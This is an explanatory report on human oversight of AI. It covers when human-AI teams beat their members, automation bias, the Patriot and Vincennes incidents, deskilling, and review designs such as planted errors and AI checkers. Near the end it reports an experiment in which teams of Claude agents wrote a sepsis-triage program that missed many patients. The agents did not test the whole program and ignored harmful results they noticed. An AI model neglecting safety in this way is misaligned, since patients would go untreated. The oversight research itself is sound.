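Organisations also tend to give better systems harder work and less supervision. Rabanser and colleagues note that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but an unacceptable autonomous system. Even with a 99% success rate, a system that handles 10,000 cases a day would fail on 100 of them, and its operators would not know which ones.

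## When does a human-machine team do better than its members?

Operators who can't predict which cases a system will get wrong may still catch some of its failures as they happen. A nurse can overrule a sepsis alarm, and a commander can reject a computer-generated plan. Organisations often have a person work with the machine because they expect the two to do better together than either would alone. In experiments, such teams have usually done better than the person alone, but on average they have done worse than the better member working alone.

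### What teamwork requires

*Ten Challenges for Making Automation a "Team Player"* (Klein, Woods and colleagues, 2004) lists four requirements for joint work, based on how people coordinate. The members agree, usually without discussing it, to work towards shared goals and to warn the others if they drop out. They can predict each other's actions well enough to plan their own. Each can redirect the others when priorities change. They maintain common ground, meaning the knowledge and assumptions they share, and repair it when it starts to break down. For example, when a critical event appeared on a large shared display during an army exercise, the brigade commander could not tell whether a member of his staff had noticed, so he called to check.

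The automation of the time met these requirements poorly. Airline pilots often wondered what their flight computers were doing, why, and what the computers would do next. If ice built up on a wing, the automation could compensate without alerting the crew, who then had to take over suddenly when the automation reached its limit. Klein and colleagues observe that alarms set to warn the crew at a fixed threshold usually go off too early or too late.

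These requirements can conflict. Klein and colleagues warn that a machine that adapts to its operator may become less predictable, which makes the operator reluctant to adapt to it. They doubted that any automation then foreseeable could fully take part in the kind of agreement people make with each other. Language models have since made machines much easier to direct, because operators can correct them in plain English, but AI agents whose behavior varies from run to run are still hard to predict.

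### Learning where the machine errs

An operator's mental model of a machine is what she believes about how it behaves. The most useful part for teamwork is her idea of when the machine will be wrong. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) use the term "error boundary" for the line between the cases a system gets right and those it gets wrong. They tested which error boundaries people can learn, using Marvin, the assistant from the experiments on updates.

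In one experiment, an AI system called Marvin advised workers on whether objects were defective. Workers gained 4 cents if they accepted a correct recommendation and lost 16 cents if they accepted a wrong one. They could also ask for the correct answer, which earned nothing. The researchers had chosen the rule for defects at random, so workers could score well only by learning when Marvin failed.

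In one version, Marvin failed only on small circles. One worker learned to override Marvin on small red circles, then lost money on small blue ones. She made most of her mistakes before round 45, by which time she had nearly worked out that colour didn't matter. Teams scored lower when the failures followed two rules instead of one, or when the objects had more features. Workers coped with some randomness. If Marvin failed on 70% or 85% of the objects that fitted the rule and never on the others, more workers made the best choice as the game went on. But if it failed on 85% of the objects that fitted the rule and 15% of the rest, the share making the best choice stayed close to half.

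The payments may partly explain that last result. When Marvin sometimes failed on objects outside the rule, workers had little to gain from trusting it on them, because accepting its advice earned an average of 0.85 × 4 − 0.15 × 16 = 1 cent, compared with 4 cents when it never failed on those objects. The researchers also discarded the lowest-scoring quarter of workers to remove people who weren't trying, so ordinary operators may learn more slowly than the results suggest.

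*Advancing Human-AI Complementarity* (2022) studied people who used an AI assistant to look for stalled blood vessels in videos. When asked if they knew what types of errors the assistant made, 72% said they didn't or were unsure. Of the 33 users whose assistant was worse at one kind of video, only nine correctly identified which kind. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) found that people overestimate AI compared with themselves, and expect an AI that is good at one task to be good at others even after seeing otherwise.

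A good mental model can also help an operator prevent failures. *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (2021) describes a battle game in which researchers planted failures in the players' AI. For example, it might stop attacking whenever an enemy was in the bottom left of the map and the player had an odd number of marines. Players who worked this out could lure the enemy elsewhere and keep using the AI. The researchers suggest that a less capable AI may make a better partner if it is simpler and more consistent. This fits the results with Marvin, but both experiments used tidy, artificial failures. *Navigating AI Errors* (2026) also notes that little research has compared patterns of AI error.

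### The arithmetic of overriding

Suppose each case has two possible answers, a machine is right on 90% of cases and a person on 80%, and their errors are independent.

| Who is right | Cases out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Both | 72 |
| Only the machine | 18 |
| Only the person | 8 |
| Neither | 2 |

A team that chose the correct answer whenever either member had it would get 98 cases right, while a team that always followed the machine would get 90. If the person overrode the machine at random in a tenth of cases, the team would get 0.9 × 90 + 0.1 × 80 = 89. Complementarity is the potential for a team whose members have different strengths to do better than any of them alone. Here that potential is eight more correct cases than the machine gets alone, but the team gains them only if the person knows when to override it.

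The two disagree on 26 cases, and the machine is right on 18 of those. If the person corrects a share c of the eight errors she could correct, and wrongly overrides a share w of the 18 cases where only the machine is right, the team's accuracy in percent is

90 + 8c − 18w.

The team beats the machine only if c is more than 2.25 times w. Someone who corrects six of the eight errors and changes five right answers to wrong ones brings the team to 91. If she corrects the same six errors but changes seven right answers to wrong ones, the team drops to 89.

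It is also optimistic to assume that the errors are independent. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) points out that human and machine judgments may be correlated because both rely on the same literature, data or conventional assumptions. A blurred photograph is also hard for both. If the person is right on only three of the machine's ten errors instead of eight, the team would get only 93 right even if it always chose the better answer.

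### What 106 experiments found

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the person alone, the AI alone and the two together. The analysis compares results across tasks using Hedges' g, which is the difference between two averages, measured in standard deviations. A negative g means the team did worse.

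| Comparison | g | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Team against the person alone | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Team against the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The same, when choosing among fixed options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| The same, when creating something | 0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| The same, when the person was better alone | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The same, when the AI was better alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

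The estimated gain on creative tasks is based on only 34 results and could be zero, although the difference between creative and decision tasks is statistically significant. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creative work often includes routine parts, such as filling in standard text, that a person can leave to the AI. In most of the decision tasks, the person and the AI each made the whole decision, and the person then chose the final answer.

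The relative skill of the two members mattered more. In an experiment by Cabrera and colleagues, people sorted photographs of birds with 81% accuracy, an AI with 73%, and teams with 90%. On spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55%, the AI 73% and teams 69%. If the errors were independent, a team that always chose the right member would have reached about 95% on birds and 88% on reviews. Teams could therefore have beaten their better member by similar margins, 14 points on birds and 15 on reviews, but the bird teams gained nine points and the review teams lost four. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also better at deciding when to trust themselves. This seems likely, since someone who can't recognise a fake review will struggle to notice when the AI has missed one. If so, giving a person the final decision may become less useful as machines improve.

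The comparison with the better member is demanding, because an organisation has to know in advance which member is better. Where law or safety requires a person to decide, the team's gain over the person alone matters more. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, object that most of the experiments gave people little chance to learn. The typical experiment had a single session of about 30 cases, with no practice and no feedback on which answers were right. Even the worker who learned about Marvin's small circles needed more than 30 rounds. Only ten of the 74 papers behind the analysis included feedback. Their results were somewhat better (g = 0.12, compared with −0.17 without feedback), but neither figure was clearly different from zero.

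### Newer models

Language models have not clearly changed the average result. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), an automated successor to the 2024 analysis, covers 1,955 comparisons of teams with people working alone and finds that teams did better, with a g of 0.53. Only 171 of these comparisons also tested the AI alone, and in those the teams did worse than their better member, with a g of −0.35 and an interval from −0.52 to −0.18. This interval overlaps with the one from 2024, so there is no good evidence that the losses have grown. The shortage of tests of the AI alone is a problem for buyers, because a buyer who sees only that doctors did better with a tool can't tell whether the tool would have done better without them.

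Some human-machine teams do better than either member alone. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-4o answered 71% of questions correctly, more than the average person, and people working with it did better than GPT-4o alone. Llama-3.1-8B scored only 39% by itself but still helped people improve. People also did better on questions that the AI could not solve alone, which suggests that they were questioning and checking its answers as well as copying them. Both models date from 2024, and people may contribute less to a team with a model that rarely needs correcting.

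In medicine, the clearest gains are over clinicians working without AI. The randomised trial *From Tool to Teammate* gave clinicians a version of GPT customised for collaboration. Their diagnostic scores were 9.9 percentage points higher than with conventional resources when the AI gave the first opinion, and 6.8 points higher when it gave the second. *Diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence-assisted radiology assessment of cancer* pooled 23 studies and found that clinicians detected 79% of cancers with AI and 66% without, and raised fewer false alarms with AI, but the overall difference in accuracy was not statistically significant.

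Results are less encouraging when the team is compared with the machine alone. *Artificial intelligence for fracture detection on computed tomography* reports that AI alone found 89% of fractures, unaided readers 83% and readers with AI 88%. False-alarm rates were almost the same for all three. Only three studies covered readers with AI, so adding a reader to the AI could slightly improve or worsen performance. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* summarises a randomised study of 227 radiologists that Pranav Rajpurkar of Harvard Medical School presented. The AI ranked chest X-rays better than 78% of the radiologists did, but using it did not improve their performance on average because they gave its output too little weight. Other users give AI output too much weight, which is known as automation bias.

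### The Air Force's planning experiments

Military planners both create plans and choose among them. The US Air Force has tested AI planning tools in a series of short experiments called DASH, in which companies build software to produce courses of action. These are alternative plans for a task such as matching aircraft and weapons to targets.

| Experiment | Military staff | AI tools |
|---|---|---|
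| DASH 2, July 2025 | 3 plans in about 16 minutes | 10 plans in about 8 seconds |
| DASH 3, September 2025 | About 19 minutes, 48% of plans viable | Under a minute, 97% viable for the best tool |

Officials gave different accounts of the AI's accuracy in DASH 2. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) reports that a general said some of the AI plans would not have worked. The errors were subtle, such as choosing the wrong sensor for the weather. The U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) calls the software's accuracy "on par with human performance" and adds that in one case, a single change to an algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70% to over 90%. Both accounts can be true, since the staff presumably made errors too.

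Checking the machine's plans could cancel much of the gain in speed. If a person needs two minutes to check a plan, checking ten takes 20 minutes, longer than the staff took to write three. Two companies each produced more than 6,000 solutions for about 20 problems in an hour. Nobody could check them all, so the tool would also have to rank them well.

The DASH 3 figures in Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* compare the best tool with typical human performance. Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026) gives further reasons for caution. The Air Force deliberately chose unfamiliar problems, gave everyone about 20 pages to read beforehand and put the staff under stress. One participant was an airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The company with the best tool had converted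 all the spreadsheets and text into a form its software could use. Colonel John Ohlund, who leads the project, said that none of the six companies' tools was ready for operational use. The simulation did not fully include weather, so DASH 3 was a weak test of whether the tools still made the kind of mistake seen in DASH 2.

Even so, the difference between 97% and 48% is large, and real crises are often stressful and unfamiliar. The comparison shows that a well-prepared tool can outplan people in such conditions, but not whether a person reviewing its plans would have removed the bad 3% or thrown out good ones. Pfaff (2026), in *From Reliability to Fit*, adds that plans are harder to judge than identifications of enemy vehicles. A failed plan may have been the best one available, and a successful one may have rested on bad reasoning. In these experiments, a "viable" plan is one that passed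 an evaluation, and it could still fail against an enemy.

Reports on later experiments give few numbers. In *USAF Sees Faster Decision-Making Speed in MASH ABMS Test* (Host, 2026), Ohlund reported much faster decisions from a follow-up in May 2026, while the analysis was still under way. *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* (Henley) describes a more recent DASH experiment in which the software gave operators and companies immediate feedback on each trial, but the article gives no error rates.

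### Ways of sharing the decision

One approach is to give people and machines the tasks each does best. According to a 2024 UK government note, AI is well placed to analyse complex problems, while people are better suited to uncertainty, where they can draw on intuition and experience. Broad divisions like this go out of date quickly. DASH 3, for example, involved a lot of uncertainty, and the people did worse than the best tool.

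Assigning each case to a person or a machine according to their measured performance is more promising. Rajpurkar proposes that AI read the X-rays on which it is confident and leave the rest to clinicians, who would see its advice only when they are unsure. Suppose a machine gets 90 of 100 cases right, with 98% accuracy on the 80 cases where it is most confident and 58% on the other 20. If a person handles those 20 and gets 80% right, the total rises to about 94, and she reads only a fifth of the cases. But if she also finds them hard and gets 55% right, the total falls to about 89. Her average accuracy over all cases would not reveal this, so an organisation has to test her on the cases it plans to give her. There is little direct evidence for this approach. Vaccaro and colleagues found only three experiments that assigned separate parts of a task in advance, with an average g of 0.22 and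 an interval that included substantial losses.

In the 2024 analysis, showing people the machine's uncertainty made no significant difference to team performance. The radiology study suggests that this average might hide both good and bad effects, since advice helped most when the AI was confident and the clinician was not, while uncertain advice made clinicians perform worse. Withholding uncertain recommendations may therefore be better than showing a percentage beside them. The screen should then mark the case as unassessed, or a busy doctor may take the missing warning to mean that the patient is fine.

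Another design asks for the person's judgment before showing the machine's, so that the machine does not influence the person. This influence can be strong. In an experiment described in AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings*, nurses rated their concern about intensive-care patients. The most accurate AI predictions improved their performance by 53% to 67%, but AI predictions could also make it much worse. In *From Tool to Teammate*, however, asking the clinician first did not help. Scores were 3 points higher when the AI went first, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The tool also combined the two opinions and criticised them, which may have made the order less important.

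Asking the person first saves no time, because she must work through every case. But it gives the organisation a record of two separate answers, so it can count how many errors her overrides correct and how many they cause. It can also combine the answers by formula. Berger and colleagues say that gains over both members are well documented when people's and machines' independent judgments are combined statistically. For example, *Deep learning-based automated detection of fetal corpus callosum abnormalities in prenatal ultrasound* averaged the model's probability with a senior doctor's confidence. The result was 98.1% accurate, compared with 97% for the model and 96.8% for the doctors. On a test of 100 cases, that is about one more correct answer than the model gave alone, which is weak evidence by itself.

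Explanations of the machine's outputs made no significant difference on average in the 2024 analysis, but Berger and colleagues found that results differed depending on whether teams also received feedback. Teams that received both explanations and feedback did better than their better member (g = 0.30), while those that received explanations without feedback did worse (g = −0.31). A person who never learns the right answer can't tell a sound explanation from a merely convincing one. The positive figure rests on only 24 results, and no experiment had varied only the feedback, so other differences between the studies may partly explain the pattern.

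Telling people where the machine makes mistakes may help more directly than explaining each answer. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023), the study that included the birds and hotel reviews, gave 225 people descriptions of how accurate the AI was on particular groups of cases. The descriptions helped them both to correct the AI's failures and to rely on it where it was more accurate. Providing them takes little effort and seems worth doing wherever developers have found a pattern in the AI's mistakes.

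Operators in high-stakes work often don't get prompt feedback. A doctor who overrides a sepsis alarm may find out within days whether she was right, but a commander who rejects a plan never learns whether it would have worked. Both could practise on past cases with known outcomes, as long as they practise with the version of the machine they will use.

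## Why do people miss the machine's errors?

Practice can teach doctors and commanders where a machine tends to go wrong, but people who know a machine makes mistakes still miss many of them. They may trust it too much, or stop paying attention because it is nearly always right. They may also lack the time, information or skill to check it, or assume that a colleague will. These problems are older than machine learning, and one of the best accounts of them comes from industrial plants.

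### What automation leaves for people to do

Bainbridge (1983) argues in *Ironies of Automation* that designers automate what they can and leave the rest to the operator. The operator then has two jobs, watching the automation and taking over when it fails, and the automation makes both harder.

An operator usually has to take over from the automation because something unusual has happened, and handling it takes more skill than normal running. But she has had less practice than someone who controls the plant by hand all day, and she knows less about its current state. Bainbridge notes that manual operators might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing. An operator who has to take over within seconds has no time to do this.

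An operator who monitors a computer has to judge a system that the company installed because it does the job better than she does. The computer may process more factors than she can, and faster, so she can't check its steps as it works. She can only decide whether the result looks acceptable, and Bainbridge calls this kind of monitoring "an impossible task". Automation can also hide a fault by compensating for it, as flight computers could with ice on a wing.

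Bainbridge suggested that if people must check a computer's decisions in detail, the computer should use methods and a speed they can follow, even if that is less efficient. Engineers could design a controller this way when they wrote its rules themselves, but the developers of a sepsis model mostly can't, because they don't know how it decides either. People can still check the output in some uses of machine learning. For example, a radiologist can look at the same X-ray as the machine and sometimes see that the machine is wrong.

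### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output, or its silence, without enough checking. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes two forms. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong advice. In an error of omission, a person does nothing because the machine raised no alarm. Both can happen without AI. In the UK Post Office scandal, 736 sub-postmasters were wrongfully prosecuted for embezzlement because people believed a faulty accounting system despite substantial evidence against it.

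It usually makes sense for people to follow a machine that is more accurate than they are. To detect automation bias, researchers therefore have to include machine errors in their studies that people could have caught.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on doctors' reasoning, describes such an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms, each with a rating supposedly suggested by a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

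| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The gap between the columns reflects both the help from correct suggestions and the harm from wrong ones. But a radiologist who rates only one mammogram in five correctly would almost certainly do better without the AI. The review warns against applying these figures directly to clinical practice because the AI was simulated.

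Language models can mislead doctors too. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from 2025 with 44 doctors in Pakistan. All had taken a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half the doctors, the researchers had put errors into the recommendations for three of the cases. These doctors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, and the others scored 84.9%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% interval 8.3 to 19.7). NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* adds that about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, with little difference between the groups.

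If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, the loss on those cases was about 28 points. Not all of that loss is due to automation bias, because the comparison group had correct advice on the same cases. A doctor who spotted an error and ignored it would still have had less help than that group. A third group without ChatGPT would have separated the effect of wrong advice from the effect of lacking correct advice. A simulated study of 223 health workers, described in *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, did have a baseline, and wrong AI advice lowered accuracy significantly below it.

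The people who benefit most from the machine may also be the most vulnerable to its errors. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, a language model's suggestions improved the diagnoses of less-experienced doctors but not those of specialists. Biased answers markedly reduced this improvement.

### Does experience with AI help?

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested how people's background in AI affects their reliance on it. They surveyed 9,000 adults, about 1,000 in each of nine countries. After five practice rounds, each person spent ten rounds identifying aircraft as friendly or hostile from their shape, with seven or ten seconds to look. In most rounds, the person then received a recommendation from a supposed AI or human analyst and could change their answer.

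People with the least background in AI switched answers after AI advice 20% of the time. The rate rose to 25% for people with a little more background, then fell to 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI and that more knowledge corrects this. But they counted switches to right and wrong answers alike, so the fall to 16% could mean that the people with the most background rejected more bad advice, or that they rejected more advice of any kind.

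In a later study, *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education from the original survey. In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer 3.9% of the time and the public 9.0%. These percentages include rounds in which the advice was right. For only the rounds with wrong advice, the estimates are 8% for cadets and 18% for the public, after adjusting for differences such as age and skill at the task.

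The study suggests, but by its own account can't prove, that military education or training in AI helps. West Point selects its students, and the cadets took the test three years after the public did. The study also reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of rounds, but this figure may overstate their distrust because it seems to include people who already had the right answer and kept it. The 516 rounds analysed for cadets are close to the total number of easy rounds with AI advice, including those where cadet and machine agreed.

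### Attention fades when errors are rare

Someone who intends to check the machine may still stop looking closely. Bainbridge cites experiments in which even highly motivated people could pay close attention for only about half an hour to a display on which very little happened. Making operators write down the readings doesn't solve this, because people can copy numbers without noticing what they are.

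Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita give an example from driving. Tesla's president tested Autopilot before the first fatal American crash involving the system, in 2016, and wrote that he had driven past exits because he was "immersed in emails or calls". In the 2016 crash, Autopilot failed to distinguish a white trailer from a bright sky while the driver was watching a film. He had ignored several alerts to keep his hands on the wheel.

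An analyst who labels images has more to do than a driver on an empty motorway, so the half-hour limit may not apply to her. But if the machine is wrong once in 1,000 images and she checks 100 a day, she will see an error about once every ten working days. If each check takes a minute, she will spend almost 17 hours checking for every error she could find. Most of this effort will seem wasted to her, even if one missed error could kill someone.

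A more accurate machine can leave more errors uncaught. Suppose a machine makes ten errors in 100 cases and its operator catches eight, leaving two. Its replacement makes only five errors, but the operator has grown used to good answers and catches two, leaving three. This example is invented, but there is some evidence for the effect. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin cite a review which found that people made significantly more errors from automation bias when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied.

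### Too little time or information: the Patriot incidents

Paying attention doesn't help if a check takes longer than the time available. If an air-defence crew needs two minutes to confirm that an aircraft is friendly but must decide within one, it has to trust the machine or refuse to fire. How hard the check is also matters when there is more time. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* notes that people defer to a machine more as its output becomes harder to verify.

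During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the US Army's Patriot air-defence system was involved in three friendly-fire incidents. According to Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, a Patriot battery was mistaken for an enemy missile system in one of them. In the other two, Patriot misclassified coalition aircraft, and three people died.

Patriot can identify an object on its radar from the object's location, speed, electronic emissions and response to a signal used to check whether it is friendly. In automatic mode, Patriot fires at threats unless a person stops it. In semi-automatic mode, it selects targets and a person decides whether to fire. In some of the incidents, Patriot was in semi-automatic mode and a person approved an attack on a misidentified target.

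In 2005 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance and found a chain of human and machine failures. It criticised the system's operating philosophy, protocols, displays and software as badly suited to the mission. Army guidance from 2002 had made automatic mode the default, because crews have very little time to respond to a ballistic missile. Critics said the training emphasised rote drills over judgement. Patriot had also done well in the 1991 Gulf War, which gave crews another reason to trust it.

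Patriot identified targets by fixed rules that engineers had written. Crews using a learned system would face much the same pressures, since short deadlines, automatic defaults and past success don't depend on how a machine reaches its answer. But those crews would probably be harder to prepare. Engineers could in principle read Patriot's rules and tell crews which friendly aircraft might look hostile. With a learned classifier, engineers would have to search for such cases by testing, and the next update might change them.

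Teaching crews to distrust the machine has its own dangers. The US Navy's Aegis air-defence system is similar to Patriot, but the Navy leaves more of the decisions to people. In 1988, during a battle with Iranian vessels, the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner and killed nearly 300 people. Aegis had correctly identified the plane as a civilian aircraft that was climbing, but the crew reported a military aircraft that was descending.

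### Loss of skill

People who rely on a machine may also lose the ability to do the task themselves. Bainbridge argued that physical skills deteriorate without use and that people recall knowledge less easily when they rarely need it. She worried that the automated plants of her day depended on former manual operators, whose successors would lack that practice.

The most discussed evidence from AI concerns colonoscopy, in which doctors examine the bowel with a camera. AI can mark possible growths on the screen. Budzyń and colleagues studied colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres, before and after the centres began using it. HMP Global Learning Network's *AI Exposure May Reduce Polyp Detection Skills* reports that doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of these examinations before AI arrived and 22.4% afterwards, a fall of 6.0 percentage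 points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5).

The study was observational, so something other than AI may have caused the fall. Patients, schedules or staffing may have changed between the two periods it compared. Once a centre has AI, the patients examined without it may also differ from those examined with it. The researchers adjusted for age and sex, but they could not adjust for every difference.

They defended their interpretation in The Hospitalist, noting that detection rates had fallen in several centres and among most of the doctors, each of whom had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. A problem at a single centre is therefore an unlikely explanation, but a change that affected all the centres is still possible. Rates also fell more in centres that had started with higher ones. That could be a real effect, but chance would produce the same pattern, because an unusually high rate tends to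 be followed by a more ordinary one.

A Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill among doctors who used AI in colonoscopy. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with AI. They counted the examinations in which the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

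| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Only the inexperienced doctors' improvement while using AI was statistically significant. For experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp after the period of AI use were 0.93 times the odds before it, with a 95% interval from 0.76 to 1.12. The Polish study's odds ratio of 0.69 lies outside that interval, but the two studies counted different growths. Some of the inexperienced doctors did very few examinations in the last phase, so the study could have missed a small change in that group.

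Both studies may be right, because the Polish doctors were still using AI for some patients when the researchers measured their work without it, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may be temporary. They cite research in which doctors' eyes moved less across the screen when AI was on. A doctor might keep that habit on days without AI and drop it once the AI is permanently removed. Neither study tested Bainbridge's larger worry, since even the inexperienced Norwegian doctors had done at least 100 colonoscopies before the trial.

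### Several reviewers, and nobody responsible

If one reviewer misses 20% of errors, two working independently should together miss only 4%. But each may check less carefully because the other is there. If both then miss 45%, together they miss about 20%, and the organisation gains nothing from the second reviewer. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility, and have studied it since the 1960s in bystanders at emergencies.

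It also seems to affect AI agents. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked agents to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average. It could not do both, so the agents had to choose between the safety target and the budget. In some runs a single agent did the whole job, and in others a manager agent divided it among eight coders. The researchers tested five of Anthropic's Claude models, typically with about 30 runs of each arrangement.

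With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the teams' programs caught a share of sepsis cases 59 percentage points lower than the single agents' programs did. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and five or less for the remaining two. Teams were less likely than single agents to test the finished program on real data, notice that it was missing patients, or try to fix it. Agents in teams tended to keep to their own part of the work even when they saw a harmful result.

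Across the five models, single agents' programs caught 24 percentage points more of the cases than the teams' programs did. When the researchers accounted for testing, noticing problems and fixing them, the gap shrank to four points. That may overstate the importance of these behaviours, because the language model used to identify them in the transcripts had access to each program's results. In a second task, recommending news articles, the behaviours explained the gap less clearly. The experiment can't show how people would behave, but human organisations can fail in a similar way when each person does an assigned part well and nobody checks the whole.

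### What might help

Training people on real failures has some support, but a general course is not enough. The doctors in Pakistan had practised evaluating AI critically and still did worse when given faulty advice, although the study had no untrained group to show how much the course helped. Bainbridge argued that people neither understand nor remember classroom knowledge well without practical exercises. She also noted that a simulator can't reproduce unknown faults, so operators need general strategies for diagnosing faults as well as drills for familiar failures. The best training material is probably a system's own past errors, mixed with cases it got right so that people don't learn to reject everything.

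**Planted test errors** would make errors less rare for the analyst. If her supervisor adds two wrong labels to her 100 images each day, she will see errors daily instead of once a fortnight. If the software tells her after each one whether she caught it, she gets feedback, and the ones she misses do no harm. The supervisor also learns how well the checking works. If the analyst catches 30 of 40 planted errors in a month, her catch rate is about 75%, give or take 13 points.

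Bainbridge warned against artificially raising a computer's failure rate, because the operator would stop trusting it. The supervisor can reduce this risk by telling the analyst that some errors are planted and reporting the machine's real error rate separately. Planted errors resemble only the mistakes that somebody has thought of, so an analyst who catches them may still miss a new kind. Even so, planting errors seems worth trying wherever real ones are rare, if only because few organisations know what their reviewers miss.

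**Workload** limits how many recommendations a person can check. If a proper check takes three minutes, one person can do 20 an hour. A system that produces 100 recommendations an hour needs five reviewers, and with only one, most of the output goes unchecked even if her name is on every approval. This matters more as software speeds up decisions, as it did for American targeting in the Iran war. In Horowitz and Kahn's experiment, participants switched to the AI's answer only about 3.5 points more often in harder rounds. But those rounds varied the time and hid more of the aircraft, so following the advice may sometimes have been sensible. Bainbridge thought that when a failure develops within seconds, the response had to be automatic and reliable. If that was impossible and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought nobody should build the plant.

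Independent information lets a reviewer catch an error that the machine's own inputs would hide. If an AI assistant bases a dose on an outdated file, a nurse who checks the dose against the same file will confirm the mistake. Bainbridge favoured wiring the most important instruments directly to the operator's panel, so that the operator could still read them if the computer failed. In a 1991 training manual, the Navy applied the same principle to aircraft that did not answer the identification signal, telling crews to send as many of their own aircraft as possible to look. The machine's explanations are a poor substitute for independent information, and *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that they can occasionally increase trust in wrong advice.

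**A second reviewer** helps only if somebody remains responsible for the whole system. Srinivasan and colleagues tried pairing each coder with a reviewer, having coders review one another, and having the manager review everyone. None of these reliably closed the gap with the single agent, even when the reviewers had instructions to check the whole system for safety problems. Telling every coder that they were personally responsible for safety didn't reliably work either. Naming one coder as safety lead, with authority to change any part of the program, helped much more, though unevenly. The most reliable arrangement was a safety lead combined with a written safety specification from the manager. In the news task, even this left one model's teams eight points short of the single agent.

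A hospital could copy this by naming one safety lead who tests the whole process, from the patient's measurements to the doctor's response, and can stop it. This is a reasonable extrapolation from AI agents, but it needs a trial with people. The safety lead would also need enough time to do the job, or the hospital would only have moved the overload to one person.

**An AI checker** has been tested directly with doctors. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 doctors trained in AI six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, and three of the recommendations contained deliberate errors. Half the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and, for each case, a traffic light showing how accurate three language models from different families rated its advice. These doctors scored 7.6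 points higher than the others (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9). That gain is about half the drop in scores that faulty advice caused in the 2025 trial, though the two trials used different ChatGPT models.

The trial tested the accuracy figure and the traffic light together, so it can't show which one helped. It may also overstate how well the checkers work, because the researchers inserted the errors deliberately and the other models had no particular reason to share them. When ChatGPT makes a mistake of its own, models trained on similar text may make it too and show a green light. An AI checker also raises Bainbridge's question of who notices when an alarm stops working. The checker seems most useful for directing a person's attention to doubtful cases, with some green ones still checked at random.

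### Can human review work, or does it mainly shift blame?

Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita call automation bias a tractable problem. They want standards for what users must understand, consistent design, and regular reviews of the rules for using each system. They accept that a person in the loop can't prevent every accident. Some evidence supports their view. In the randomised trial *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, general cardiologists reported clinically significant fabrications in 6.5% of an AI system's responses. Cardiologists overseeing the system usually caught these, and the cardiologists and the system together made fewer errors overall.

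Critics reply that designers often add a human reviewer because they have no better solution. Igor Cherepinsky, who led autonomy work at the helicopter maker Sikorsky, says in a Breaking Defense article that designers hand control back to a person when they don't know how to do something, even if that person may have no chance of success. Paul Scharre, a specialist in military technology, calls it unreasonable to expect someone to do nothing 99% of the time "and then leap in". If the person fails, investigators can record a human error and leave the design alone.

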